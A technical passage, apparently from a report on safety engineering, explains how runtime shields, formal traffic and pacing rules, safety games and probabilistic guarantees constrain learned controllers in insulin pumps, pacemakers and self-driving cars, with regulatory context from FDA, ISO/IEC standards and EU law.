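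### Whether a shield counts as a risk control

Three international standards provide much of the engineering detail. ISO 14971 covers risk management, IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, and IEC 60601-1-10 covers closed-loop controllers. FDA recommends that makers of closed-loop devices follow ISO 14971 and either IEC 60601-1-10 or an equivalent method.

Under ISO 14971, a shield is a type of risk control called a protective measure. The standard ranks protective measures below inherently safe design and above warnings and training. If a pump can do its job with a small motor that physically cannot deliver a dangerous dose, that motor is preferable to a shield under the standard.

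The manufacturer must verify that it has implemented the risk control and that the control reduces the risk. A proof, together with verification of the code, is strong evidence of correct implementation. Whether the shield reduces risk also depends on the patients and the sensor. The manufacturer must then check whether the shield creates new hazards or worsens existing ones.

Suppose a failing sensor reads 75 mg/dL when the patient's glucose is 250. If no earlier insulin is still active, the shield will permit a dose of only 0.125 units, because 75 − 0.125 × 40 = 70. If this continues for many hours, the patient could develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids caused by too little insulin. The base controller reads the same sensor and might have cut the dose anyway, but the shield guarantees the cut. The manufacturer must record this hazard in its risk file, estimate the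 risk and decide whether to add another control, such as an alarm that sounds after the shield has withheld insulin for a certain time. If the remaining risk is too high and the manufacturer cannot reduce it further, it must show that the medical benefit outweighs the risk.

IEC 62304 assigns software to safety class A, B or C according to the harm a failure could cause. Class C is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, and it has the most demanding design and verification requirements. When classifying software, the manufacturer must assume that it will fail, so the manufacturer cannot justify a lower class for a learned controller by arguing that it rarely proposes an overdose.

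A risk control outside the software system, such as separate hardware or an independent software system, can justify a lower class. A shield on its own processor might therefore reduce the work needed on the base controller, much as ISO 26262 allows for cars. If both run in the same software system, the manufacturer has to show that they are adequately separate. The shield itself would almost certainly be in class C. But a shield that prevents only low glucose would probably not lower the base controller's class, because too little insulin can also kill. To gain the full advantage, the shield would also have to protect against prolonged high glucose.

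IEC 60601-1-10 covers how the whole loop responds to changes and disturbances, including how long the controlled variable takes to settle and how far it overshoots the target. The manufacturer should measure these with the shield on, since reducing a dose slows the return to target. The standard also has requirements for fallback modes, which a device enters when it detects a fault and stops closed-loop operation. Reducing a dose from 2 units to 1.75 involves no fault, so the manufacturer should describe it as a limit on normal operation and log it separately from fallbacks.

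### European device law and the AI Act

The European Union puts automatic insulin delivery in class III, its highest risk class. Under Rule 22 of the Medical Device Regulation, a treatment device is in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. The rule lists closed-loop systems as an example. Implanted pacemakers are also in class III. Software that drives a device is in the same class as the device, so a company cannot avoid the rule by selling its dosing algorithm as a separate app.

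Before sale, a notified body must assess the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states designate for this work. Class III devices normally need clinical investigations, with exceptions such as some modifications of a manufacturer's existing device. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A shield that prevents every low reading by keeping patients' glucose high would be unlikely to meet that condition.

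The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment, so a learned insulin controller would qualify. A shield that only carries out rules written by people might fall outside the Act's definition of AI. It is less clear whether a shield that an algorithm computed from a model of the body would also fall outside it. This matters little in practice, because the learned controller brings the product under the Act anyway.

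A shield helps a manufacturer meet some of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act requires these systems to be robust, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A shield does not help meet the requirements on training data, which concern how the manufacturer selected and checked the data. The notified body examines compliance with the Act as part of the device assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a separate procedure.

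The Act has a provision similar to FDA's change control plans. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the manufacturer specified at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. However, the Medical Device Regulation has its own rules on changes to approved devices, so the manufacturer may still need its notified body's agreement.

None of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to devices yet. An amending law, the Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. Manufacturers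 should check the status of that proposal before planning around the 2028 date. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

### How the evidence differs from that for vehicles

Device regulators weigh the risks to a patient against the benefits to the same patient. An insulin system that sometimes causes low glucose may still be acceptable if patients are better off overall than with their alternatives. A robotaxi, by contrast, can endanger pedestrians who gain nothing from the ride, and the draft UN rule against causing collisions makes no allowance for benefits. A very cautious shield is therefore harder to defend for an insulin pump than for a robotaxi. Every unit of insulin the shield withholds has a medical downside for the patient, which a clinical trial can measure.

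Medical devices also need much more evidence about their users than robotaxis do. A robotaxi's passengers have little to do with its driving, but a patient with an insulin pump enters meals, replaces parts and can often request extra doses. Suppose she asks for 2 units, sees that the pump has delivered 1.75 and adds the missing 0.25 by hand. If the shield does not check manual doses, her glucose falls to 60 mg/dL, as it would without a shield. Sha's morphine pump had to be safe however often the patient pressed the button. An insulin shield needs to meet the same standard, or its developer needs to show that patients will not work around it.

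FDA recommends that human-factors studies look for problems specific to automation, such as users who trust the device too much or gradually lose the skill to manage without it. Most such studies use simulated conditions, but FDA warns that these errors can be hard to predict and may appear only in real use. If the instructions rely on a user to notice a dangerous situation and step in, the manufacturer should supply results showing that users can do so.

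Simulated patients have an unusually well-established role. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control. The agency's current guidance allows computer models of patients to replace or supplement animal or clinical studies, depending on the evidence for the model. The special controls for insulin controllers still require clinical data, much as the UN driving rules require track and road tests alongside simulation.

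FDA expects manufacturers to test a patient model against data that they did not use to build it. It also notes that the model for evaluating a device will generally differ from the simpler one used to design the controller. This difference is especially important for a shield, because if the shield and the simulated patient are both built on the assumption that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, the shield will pass every test even if the figure is wrong for half the patients who will wear the pump.

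## Writing rules that a shield can enforce

Legislators write traffic laws for drivers who have common sense, and medical societies write guidelines for clinicians who know the patient. A shield's developer has to turn both into formulas with exact numbers, few of which appear in the original texts. Each number the developer adds is a judgement about safety, and the shield will enforce it even if the judgement is poor.

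### A red light in signal temporal logic

Article 38(3) of China's road traffic regulations prohibits vehicles from passing a red light, except that vehicles turning right "can pass without hindering the passage of vehicles or pedestrians". Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, turned this and other articles into formulas so that they could test driving software in simulation. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, then used the same rule language for runtime enforcement. If "near" means less than 2 metres from the stop line or the junction, the REDriver version amounts to two lines:

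```
□( (red ∧ near ∧ ¬right) → ◇[0,3] (speed < 0.5) )
□( (red ∧ near ∧ right ∧ ¬PriorityV(20) ∧ ¬PriorityP(20)) → ◇[0,2] (speed > 0.5) )
```

This notation is signal temporal logic, which expresses rules about quantities that change over time. The box means "always", and ◇[0,3] means "at some moment in the next 3 seconds". The other symbols mean "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). A car that comes near a red light and isn't turning right must slow to below 0.5 m/s within 3 seconds. A car turning right must exceed 0.5 m/s within 2 seconds, unless a vehicle or pedestrian with priority is within 20 metres.

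The law forbids passing the light, but the formula restricts only speed. Suppose the robotaxi is still doing 40 km/h when it comes within 2 metres of the line. It needs 18 metres and 2.7 seconds to stop, so it stops 16 metres past the line, in the middle of the junction, and satisfies the formula. A car could even cross on red in short bursts if it slowed below 0.5 m/s at least once every 3 seconds.

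The line for right turns departs further from the law, because the article permits a driver to turn right on red but the formula requires it. This makes sense in a test, where a car that never moves off has failed. In a shield, it would force the car onto the crossing even if the base controller was waiting because a parked van hid half the crossing. The formula also omits the article's protection for pedestrians. It lifts the duty to move when someone with priority is within 20 metres, but it doesn't require a right-turning car to stop.

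Signal temporal logic has no symbol for permission, so a formula can only express requirements. A developer who wants to permit right turns on red should leave them out of the prohibition on passing a red light, and write the duty to give way as a separate prohibition on entering an occupied crossing.

Sun and colleagues chose the constants themselves. They describe them as configurable and say that they reduce the vagueness of the law. For example, the article doesn't specify how quickly a car should move off, so the LawBreaker version uses 2 time steps and lets users change the figure. LawBreaker counts a pedestrian on a crossing as "ahead" within 5 metres, whereas the REDriver formula uses 20 metres. Both use a speed threshold of 0.5, but it is in km/h in LawBreaker and m/s in REDriver, which makes REDriver's threshold 3.6 times higher.

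Such choices are reasonable in a research tool that flags suspicious driving for someone to examine. In a safety case, each constant needs a named person who can defend it. A brake engineer could defend a distance with measurements, and a traffic lawyer could say how long a driver may hesitate. Rules that need fewer constants are better still. The rule "While the light is red, the front of a car that is not turning right never crosses the stop line" has no constants, and the shield can compute when to brake from its environment model. In *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) enforced a stop-line rule closer to this on a real car, which had to halt before the line for a specified time.

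Signal temporal logic can also measure how close a car is to breaking a rule. If the limit is 90 km/h and the car peaks at 85, the margin is 5. REDriver predicts the margin from the car's planned path and changes the plan when the margin falls below a threshold set by experiment. When several conditions must hold together, the overall margin is the smallest of their margins. This may mean comparing a distance in metres with a speed in metres per second, so switching the speed to km/h could change when the enforcer acts. An assessor should therefore check the units and the threshold as well as the constants in the rule.

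Most traffic law can be put into this form. Sun and colleagues found 60 Chinese provisions that constrain an automated vehicle and could express 57 of them. One of the exceptions requires drivers to "obey the instructions" of ferry staff, which was too vague to formalize. But the right-turn formula is among the 57, so a provision's formula may still need correcting.

### A following distance and its assumptions

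Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from mechanics instead of a statute. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as a transparent model of the minimum that every self-driving car must do. Its best-known rule sets the gap to the car ahead.

The rule assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes some time to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that time. It then brakes with at least a certain force. The gap must be long enough for the rear car to stop without touching the front one:

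d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2c

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking the rear car will apply, and c is the hardest braking the front car might apply. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the rear car covers 7.25 metres before it brakes and reaches 15 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 28.1 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 12.25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 7.25 + 28.1 − 12.25, or 23.1 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

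| Assumption changed | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 23.1 m |
| Own car brakes at 6 m/s² or more, instead of 4 | 13.8 m |
| Own car takes 1 second to respond, instead of 0.5 | 34.8 m |
| Car ahead can brake at 10 m/s², instead of 8 | 25.6 m |

A developer has good commercial reasons to prefer the 13.8-metre gap, since a robotaxi that leaves long gaps is slow and other drivers will keep cutting in. But the shorter gap is safe only if the robotaxi always brakes at 6 m/s² or more. If its brakes deliver only 4 m/s² when the car ahead stops hard, it will hit that car at about 31 km/h. IEEE 2846 leaves such values to the developer, who therefore has to justify each one with measurements in the safety case.

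*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion, and proved that cars following the rules do not collide in the lengthwise direction. Such a proof cannot show whether the right gap is 23.1 or 13.8 metres, because the algebra is valid for both.

According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the RSS rules would lead to zero accidents if every car in traffic followed them. Other drivers won't, so the guarantee for a single car is weaker. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) states as a theorem that a car following the policy "won't be held responsible for an accident". It adds that delays complicate even this guarantee, because the moment at which blame begins may differ between the two cars in an accident. The draft UN rule that a system's driving must not cause collisions also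 concerns responsibility, so RSS fits it fairly well. RSS is less help in meeting the requirement to match a careful human driver, who will often slow down for someone else's mistake.

A rule that looks simpler can depend on the same assumptions without stating them. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) enforced the rule that a car with adaptive cruise control stays more than 10 metres behind the car in front. Their enforcer delayed one command to accelerate, suppressed another, and inserted its own command to slow down. It also acted between the controller's one-second ticks, which is useful because a car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres between ticks. However, the example assumes the car in front holds a constant 50 km/h. If that car could brake, a 10-metre gap would be less than half of what RSS requires under the first set of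 assumptions above.

### Timing rules for a pacemaker

The basic rules for a pacemaker are about timing. *Show, Don't Tell* (2024) says that, at a minimum, the device must pace at the set lower rate when it detects no valid natural beat, and must never pace faster than the set upper rate.

A dual-chamber pacemaker senses and paces both an atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, and a ventricle, one of the lower ones. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2017), in *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems*, designed an enforcer that sits between such a pacemaker and the heart. They gave it five rules, in which a "beat" may be natural or the result of a pacing pulse:

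| Rule | Can pacing alone keep it? |
|---|---|
| P1: The device never paces the atrium and ventricle at the same moment | Yes, by withholding a pulse |
| P2: A ventricular beat follows each atrial beat within a set time | Yes, by pacing the ventricle |
| P3: An atrial beat follows each ventricular beat within a set time | Yes, by pacing the atrium |
| P4: Two ventricular beats are never closer than the upper-rate interval | No, because the heart may beat early |
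| P5: Two ventricular beats are never further apart than the lower-rate interval | Yes, by pacing the ventricle |

The team wrote each rule as a timed automaton, which is a small diagram of states with a clock. The automaton for P2 has three states and starts in a waiting state. An atrial beat sets the clock to zero and moves the automaton to a counting state, and a ventricular beat takes it back to waiting. If the clock passes the limit first, say 150 milliseconds, the automaton enters a violation state that it can never leave. If the ventricle has not beaten by the last permitted tick, and the pacemaker has sent no pulse, the enforcer sends one.

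Counting in ticks introduces an error, but Pinisetty and colleagues proved that it is always less than one tick, which was a millisecond in their system. They could therefore show that the automaton closely matches the written rule, which is much harder to show for a rule that includes "without hindering".

Clinicians set the limits for each patient, so the developer has to verify the rules for every combination of limits a clinician can program. *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019) instead proposes building custom enforcement hardware for each patient and checking it with a model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach.

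### Forecast rules for insulin

A forecast rule for an insulin pump needs a threshold, an account of the insulin already in the body, and a time horizon. One such rule is "After any dose, forecast glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL for the next four hours, counting all insulin that has yet to act."

The shield's forecast horizon must be at least as long as the insulin's action. The earlier patient is at 180 mg/dL with one unit still to act, and the base controller proposes 2 more. If all the insulin acts evenly over four hours, half of the 3 units will have acted after two hours, so the forecast is 180 − 1.5 × 40 = 120 mg/dL. A shield with a two-hour horizon would therefore approve the dose, along with any other dose up to 4.5 units. But two hours after the 2-unit dose, the patient would still have 1.5 units left to act and would fall to 60 mg/dL even if the pump delivered nothing more.

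A clinician also has to decide whether the rule should count food the patient has announced but not yet eaten. If she announces a snack that should raise her glucose by 40 mg/dL, a rule that counts it allows 2.75 units instead of 1.75. If she then doesn't eat, her glucose falls to 30 mg/dL. A rule that ignores food avoids this danger but leaves her glucose high after every meal. The clinician can also define a compromise, such as giving part of the dose after she has started eating.

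The developer also has to justify the threshold of 70 mg/dL. If the sensor can read 20 mg/dL too high, a developer who wants the patient's actual glucose to stay above 70 has to set the threshold at 90.

### Which rules a shield can enforce

Adding a deadline to an "eventually" rule, which no monitor can enforce, makes it a rule that a monitor can check. "A ventricular beat follows within 150 milliseconds" is a safety rule because a monitor can detect a violation once 150 milliseconds have passed without a beat. But the shield may still be unable to meet the deadline. A pacemaker can always send a pulse in time, whereas a robotaxi can move off within 2 seconds only if the road ahead is clear.

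*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) gives a test for safety rules written as automata. A rule is enforceable if every non-violating state has at least one next step that avoids a violation. Some rules fail because they contain dead ends, which are non-violating states from which every next step leads to a violation. The pump patient at 120 mg/dL with 1.5 units still to act is in a dead end.

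The developer can often repair such a rule by treating dead ends as violations. This may create new dead ends one step earlier, so the developer repeats the procedure until none are left. The repaired rule is stricter than the original. For the pump, it forbids the 2-unit dose instead of applying only once the reading is low. If the starting state itself is left with no acceptable next step, no enforcer can enforce the rule.

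The test is too weak for physical systems. A "step" consists of an input from the environment and an output from the controller, and the test checks only whether some acceptable pair exists. That is enough for an enforcer that may change both, but an ordinary shield can't control when the heart beats or the traffic light changes, so it has to pass a harder test. For every input the environment model allows, it must have an output that keeps the rule. P4 passes the easier test but fails the harder one, because no pulse can prevent an early natural beat. Developers usually compute shields by solving safety games, which are mathematical games that include the harder test.

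An assumption about the environment can sometimes make a rule enforceable. A robotaxi doing 40 km/h cannot stop in time if the light turns red when the car is 10 metres from the line. But if the car is too close to stop when the light turns yellow, it will reach the line within about 1.6 seconds at that speed. If yellow always lasts at least that long, the shield can let the car continue when it is too close to stop and brake it otherwise. The shield can then enforce the rule against crossing on red, but the safety case has to include evidence about how long yellow lasts at every junction in the operational design domain.

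Rules that can each be enforced alone may conflict when combined. If a patient's upper rate is 130 beats per minute, P4 requires at least 462 milliseconds between ventricular beats. When an atrial beat comes 200 milliseconds after a ventricular one, P2 requires another ventricular beat by 350 milliseconds, but P4 forbids one before 462. Pacemakers usually resolve this by delaying the ventricular pulse or by ignoring atrial signals for a fixed period after each ventricular beat. The specification has to include whichever solution the developer chooses.

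An insulin pump's rules can conflict in a similar way. Suppose a second rule requires the pump to deliver at least one unit whenever glucose has been above 250 mg/dL for two hours. A patient at 260 with 4.5 units still to act is heading for 80, and one more unit would take her to 40. The rule against low glucose should take priority because it prevents the more immediate danger, but the pump should also alert someone that her glucose has been high for so long.

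Lin and colleagues handle several broken traffic rules at once by joining them into one formula and checking whether a change to the car's plan can satisfy them all. They also calculate how late such a change can be made. If no plan satisfies every rule, the shield needs an order of priority, and that order is a safety claim, just like the braking figure in RSS. For example, the developer should decide before deployment what a robotaxi at a red light does when an ambulance with its siren on is stuck behind it.

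### Enforcers that change what the controller senses

Pinisetty and colleagues handle P4 by letting the enforcer alter the pacemaker's inputs. Suppose the ventricle beats naturally 300 milliseconds after its previous beat. The enforcer deletes this beat from the signal the pacemaker receives. The edited signal then satisfies P4, although the patient's heart has still beaten twice in 300 milliseconds.

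An assessor should be suspicious of this, because the guarantee now covers the record instead of the patient, and the pacemaker then times its next pulse from incomplete information. The paper's algorithm also picks at random among the edits that satisfy the rule. If P4 were the only rule, the algorithm could delete the ventricular beat and also insert an atrial beat that never happened. The paper defines an alternative that changes as few signals as possible, which would be much easier to defend.

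The same technique would be dangerous in an insulin pump. An enforcer with the rule "glucose never reads below 70 mg/dL" could satisfy it by changing a reading of 60 to 70, and the patient's low-glucose alarm would not sound.

Editing an input is reasonable when the developer has reason to think that the edited signal is closer to the truth than the original. Pacemakers already ignore signals during refractory periods, short intervals after a beat when the device would probably misread what it senses. In the 2016 trial, Pinisetty and colleagues used a simulated heart with deliberately flawed signals. Their enforcer removed simultaneous atrial and ventricular beats and added about 12% to the running time. Editing can also block false signals from an attacker.

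Altering an input raises fewer doubts when the input is a command. If a driver presses the brake while cruise control is on, an enforcer can cancel the cruise request and pass on the brake command, as Pinisetty and colleagues suggest. This resolves the conflict between the two commands without misrepresenting the state of the road.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by writing rules about outputs only. Pinisetty and colleagues guarantee that their enforcer will not change the inputs under such rules. P4 could become "the device never paces the ventricle within 462 milliseconds of a ventricular beat". *End to End Verification and Validation with SPIN* (2013) similarly sets upper and lower limits on the rate of pacing, which the device controls. If input editing is unavoidable, the device should store both the original and edited signals, and its alarms should use the original.

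### Checking a specification

The developer should first trace every rule to a hazard, and every hazard to a rule or some other safeguard. The requirement to slow below 0.5 m/s within 3 seconds fails this check, because the hazard is a car in the junction and a car can meet the requirement while still there. Tracing hazards to rules reveals omissions, such as the right-turn formula's failure to protect the pedestrian. Each constant also needs a source, a unit and a responsible person.

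The developer next tests the rules for conflicts, and a computer can do most of this. The developer combines the automata for all the rules and repeats the search for dead ends, allowing every input in the environment model. Each conflict should come with a concrete case, like the atrial beat at 200 milliseconds, so that a clinician or traffic expert can decide which rule takes priority. Simulated cases will miss conflicts that depend on rare timing, so the search should cover the whole model when the model is small enough.

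The developer can then replay recorded cases. The recordings should include ordinary drives by careful drivers, near misses and crashes, or months of glucose data with the low readings marked. The developer should count how often a rule forbids something that a careful driver did safely and how often it permits something that led to harm. Replay can't show what would have happened after an intervention, because the other drivers in a recording don't react. A simulator can show this, but the developer then has to check the simulator too. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from the formal model to measure how well a simulation agrees with it, and feeds counterexamples from the simulation back to the model.

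Expert reviewers will find more mistakes if they judge situations instead of formulas. Few traffic lawyers read signal temporal logic, but any of them can say whether a car may stop 16 metres past the line. It helps to have two reviewers judge the same scenes separately, because their disagreements often point to an ambiguity in the law. The developer should include scenes just inside and just outside each limit, such as one with a pedestrian at 19 metres and one with a pedestrian at 21.

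Finally, someone should search for harmful behaviour that satisfies every rule. LawBreaker is a good starting point. It uses fuzzing, which generates many variations of a test and keeps those that come closest to a chosen kind of failure. The tool varies the positions and speeds of other road users, the time of day and the weather, and searches for as many different ways of breaking each law as it can. Sun and colleagues ran it on Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving software, and found that Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws they tested. Accidents occurred in 173 of the generated tests. They gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects, so perception errors did not cause these results.

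To check a specification, the developer would reverse the search's goal, rewarding tests that come close to a collision and discarding every run in which the car breaks a rule. Any crash that remains exposes a gap in the rules. For a pump, the search would vary meals, exercise, sensor errors and extra manual doses, and look for patients who come to harm while the shield reports no violation. Each gap will probably need a new rule or a stricter constant, and the developer must then repeat the conflict test, because a new rule can create new dead ends.

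## Building the shield and proving its guarantee

Once the rules are ready, the developer can compute a shield from them and the environment model by solving a safety game, in which the controller plays against the environment. At each step, the controller chooses an action and the environment chooses any response the model allows. The controller wins if the system never enters an unsafe state, meaning one that breaks a rule.

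The algorithm works backwards from failure, much like the repair of dead ends in a rule, but it allows for every response in the model:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever the controller does, the environment has a response that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. Keep the unmarked states as the safe set. In each of them, the shield allows only those actions that lead to another unmarked state for every possible response.

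### A car approaching a crossing

This example is small enough to work by hand. A pedestrian remains on a crossing throughout, so the car must not pass the line. Time advances in steps of one second, and the car's speed is 0, 5 or 10 m/s. In each step the controller can brake by 5 m/s, hold its speed, or accelerate by 5 m/s up to the limit of 10 m/s. The car then travels for one second at its new speed. Distances to the line are multiples of 5 metres.

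The algorithm first marks every state beyond the line. It then marks a car that is exactly at the line and doing 10 m/s, because even braking takes it 5 metres past. A car doing 10 m/s with 5 metres left stays unmarked. Braking brings it to the line at 5 m/s, and braking again stops it there. Another pass marks nothing new, so at 10 m/s the car needs 5 metres. The finished shield fits in a small table of the distances at which it allows each action:

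| Speed | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 5 m or more | Any distance | Any distance |
| 5 m/s | 15 m or more | 5 m or more | Any distance |
| 10 m/s | Already at the limit | 15 m or more | 5 m or more |

Now suppose the brakes act one step late. The state must then also record whether a braking command is waiting to take effect. A car doing 10 m/s with no such command waiting travels 10 metres before it slows, then 5 metres at 5 m/s before stopping. The algorithm's first pass marks this car at 0 and 5 metres, because it will cross the line before the brakes act. The second pass marks it at 10 metres, because a second later it will be at the line and still doing 10 m/s. The car therefore needs 15 metres.

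Both proofs are valid, but only one of the models matches a given car. If a developer installs the shield from the table on a car with late brakes, the shield lets the car hold 10 m/s at 15 metres from the line. A second later, with 5 metres left, the shield commands braking. The car crosses the line at full speed and stops 10 metres beyond it.

A developer who doesn't know how fast the brakes respond can let the environment choose between prompt and late braking. The algorithm then returns 15 metres. The guarantee covers both kinds of car, but a car with prompt brakes has to start braking earlier than necessary.

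The model has to limit what pedestrians can do, though. If a pedestrian could appear on the crossing at any moment, even when the car was already there, entering a crossing would never be safe, and the algorithm would produce a shield that kept the robotaxi waiting at every crossing forever. The model could assume, for example, that nobody steps out when the car is too close to stop. Some pedestrians do, so the safety case needs evidence of how often this happens.

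### What the proof establishes

The proof is by induction. The system starts in the safe set. In every safe state, the shield allows at least one action, and every action it allows leads to another safe state, whatever the environment does. Since no safe state breaks a rule, the system never breaks one. The proof doesn't depend on how the base controller picks its proposals, so it still holds after the controller is retrained.

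The algorithm often finds limits that nobody wrote down. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry, whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because water may flow in at 2 litres a second for three seconds. An assessor can check a few derived limits by hand, and a surprising one often points to a mistake in the model.

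Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, there is some environment consistent with the model in which that action could lead to a violation, no matter what the controller did afterwards. This guarantee is weaker when the model is vague, because a vague model is consistent with many environments. For example, the pump patient is at 180 mg/dL with one unit of insulin still to act, and the controller proposes 2 more units. If the model says each unit lowers glucose by exactly 40 mg/dL, the shield allows 1.75 units. If the model allows anything from 40 to 60 mg/dL, the shield must cut the dose to 0.83 units. A patient whose glucose really falls by 40 mg/dL per unit then ends up at about 107 mg/dL, because the shield withheld more than half of a nearly correct dose, even though it interfered as little as its model permits.

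Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won by the controller if the environment does something that the model rules out. This makes mathematical sense because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, but it means the proof places no requirement on what the shield does after such an event. A developer should therefore make the shield detect these events, record them as evidence that the model is wrong, and switch to the fallback.

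### Guarantees with probabilities

To give an absolute guarantee, a shield must guard against a one-in-a-million event in the model as if it were certain to happen, which can make the shield useless. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of sensors, which rarely fail but can cause catastrophe when they do. A model in which sensors never fail is too optimistic, but if they always fail, no action is safe.

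A probabilistic shield uses a model that gives each response a probability. For each action, it calculates the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps, and allows the action if that probability is below a threshold. The number of steps has to be finite because even a tiny risk at every step makes reaching an unsafe state almost certain over unlimited time.

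The calculation assumes that the controller will take the safest available actions from then on, which a learned controller may not do. Suppose the total risk over four decisions must not exceed 10%, and at each decision the controller can take an action with a 10% risk or one with none. The shield allows the risky action at all four decisions, because each time the controller could avoid it afterwards. A controller that takes it every time runs a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%.

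The gap is much wider in a device that makes thousands of decisions. A pump that doses every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If its shield allows a one-in-10,000 risk of low glucose at each dose, and the controller always runs at that limit, the patient can expect about ten low-glucose events a year. An assessor should therefore ask whether a threshold applies to a dose, a day or the life of the device.

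One remedy is to give the controller a risk budget that shrinks as it takes risks. A budget of 10% would cover the risky action once. If the action carried a 2% risk, the budget would cover five uses (a total risk of 9.6%) but not a sixth (11.4%). *ProSh* (2025) attaches a budget of this kind to each state and does not need a known model, but its guarantee is approximate and concerns an expected, discounted cost, in which later harm counts for less. At a discount of 1% per step, a low reading 100 doses from now, or about eight hours, counts only 37% as much as one now, which makes little sense for a patient about to go to sleep.

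le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, offer a stronger guarantee. They also add information to each state, and their shield strictly limits the undiscounted probability of reaching an unsafe state, both in training and in use. In return, the developer must know the safety-related part of the model, including its probabilities. For an approved product this is the better bargain, because the authority will want to see the model anyway.

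*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that a shield cannot both keep the total risk within a bound and be maximally permissive. Suppose half of a robotaxi's trips pass a school and half pass a market, and at each place the controller could take a shortcut with a 20% risk of breaking a rule. If the limit is 10% over all trips, the shield can allow the shortcut at either place but not at both. Whichever one it blocks, a controller that took only that shortcut would have stayed within the limit. The developer has to choose which shortcut to block, and this determines whether schoolchildren or shoppers bear the risk, so the choice and the reason for it belong in the safety case.

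### Continuous motion

Even if the brakes respond on time, the crossing example underestimates the stopping distance because the modelled car drops to its new speed at the start of each second, whereas a real car slows gradually. Braking at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s, a real car covers 7.5 metres in the first second and 2.5 in the next, so it needs 10 metres instead of 5. A developer who wants to keep the one-second steps should make each approximation overestimate the stopping distance. If the modelled car travels each second at its old speed, it stops in 15 metres, which is longer than necessary but safe.

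Reachability analysis avoids the grid. It calculates the set of all states that a system could reach from a given set of starting states. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) explains that the system can become unsafe if and only if this set includes an unsafe state. For example, a pedestrian who stands 6 metres from a car's path and moves at no more than 3 m/s could be anywhere within 3 metres of her starting point after one second, and could reach the path after two. A car 5 metres long travelling at 10 m/s will have passed her in time if its front starts no more than 15 metres from the point where she would enter its path, but otherwise it must be able to stop.

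Exact sets usually take too long to compute, so developers use approximations that are slightly too large. This is safe for the pedestrian's movements but not for the car's own options, because an oversized set includes manoeuvres that the car cannot perform or that break a rule. Lin and colleagues use oversized sets to search for a new path and then check the path itself before the car follows it.

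Pek, Althoff and colleagues call this kind of checking on the road "online verification" in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*). *SanDRA* (2025), for example, applies reachability analysis to driving decisions that a large language model proposes. The system predicts everywhere that other road users could legally go and excludes those places from the car's plan. In parallel, it calculates a fail-safe trajectory, which is a path from the car's plan to a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely. On a motorway, that state might be following the car ahead under a cruise controller that has been separately proven safe. If the system cannot verify a new plan, the car can follow the last fail-safe trajectory the system found. The induction is the same as for a safety game, except that the invariant is "a verified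 fail-safe trajectory exists" instead of "the state is in the safe set".

The proof assumes that other road users behave legally, which is a large assumption in a city. A cyclist who jumps a red light may be outside the predicted set, and the proof would then not cover her. *SanDRA*'s collision check covers the whole predicted set, but its check of traffic rules gives a weaker assurance because it uses only the most likely paths of other vehicles. An assessor should not treat the assurance about collisions as if it also applied to traffic rules.

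Evidence from real vehicles is still limited. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* cites work showing that online verification is feasible for automatic lane changes on a Cadillac SRX. A busy crossing is harder, because pedestrians can change direction almost instantly and their reachable sets soon cover the road. The paper's own method keeps the sets smaller by estimating what each pedestrian intends to do, so the guarantee depends on those estimates.

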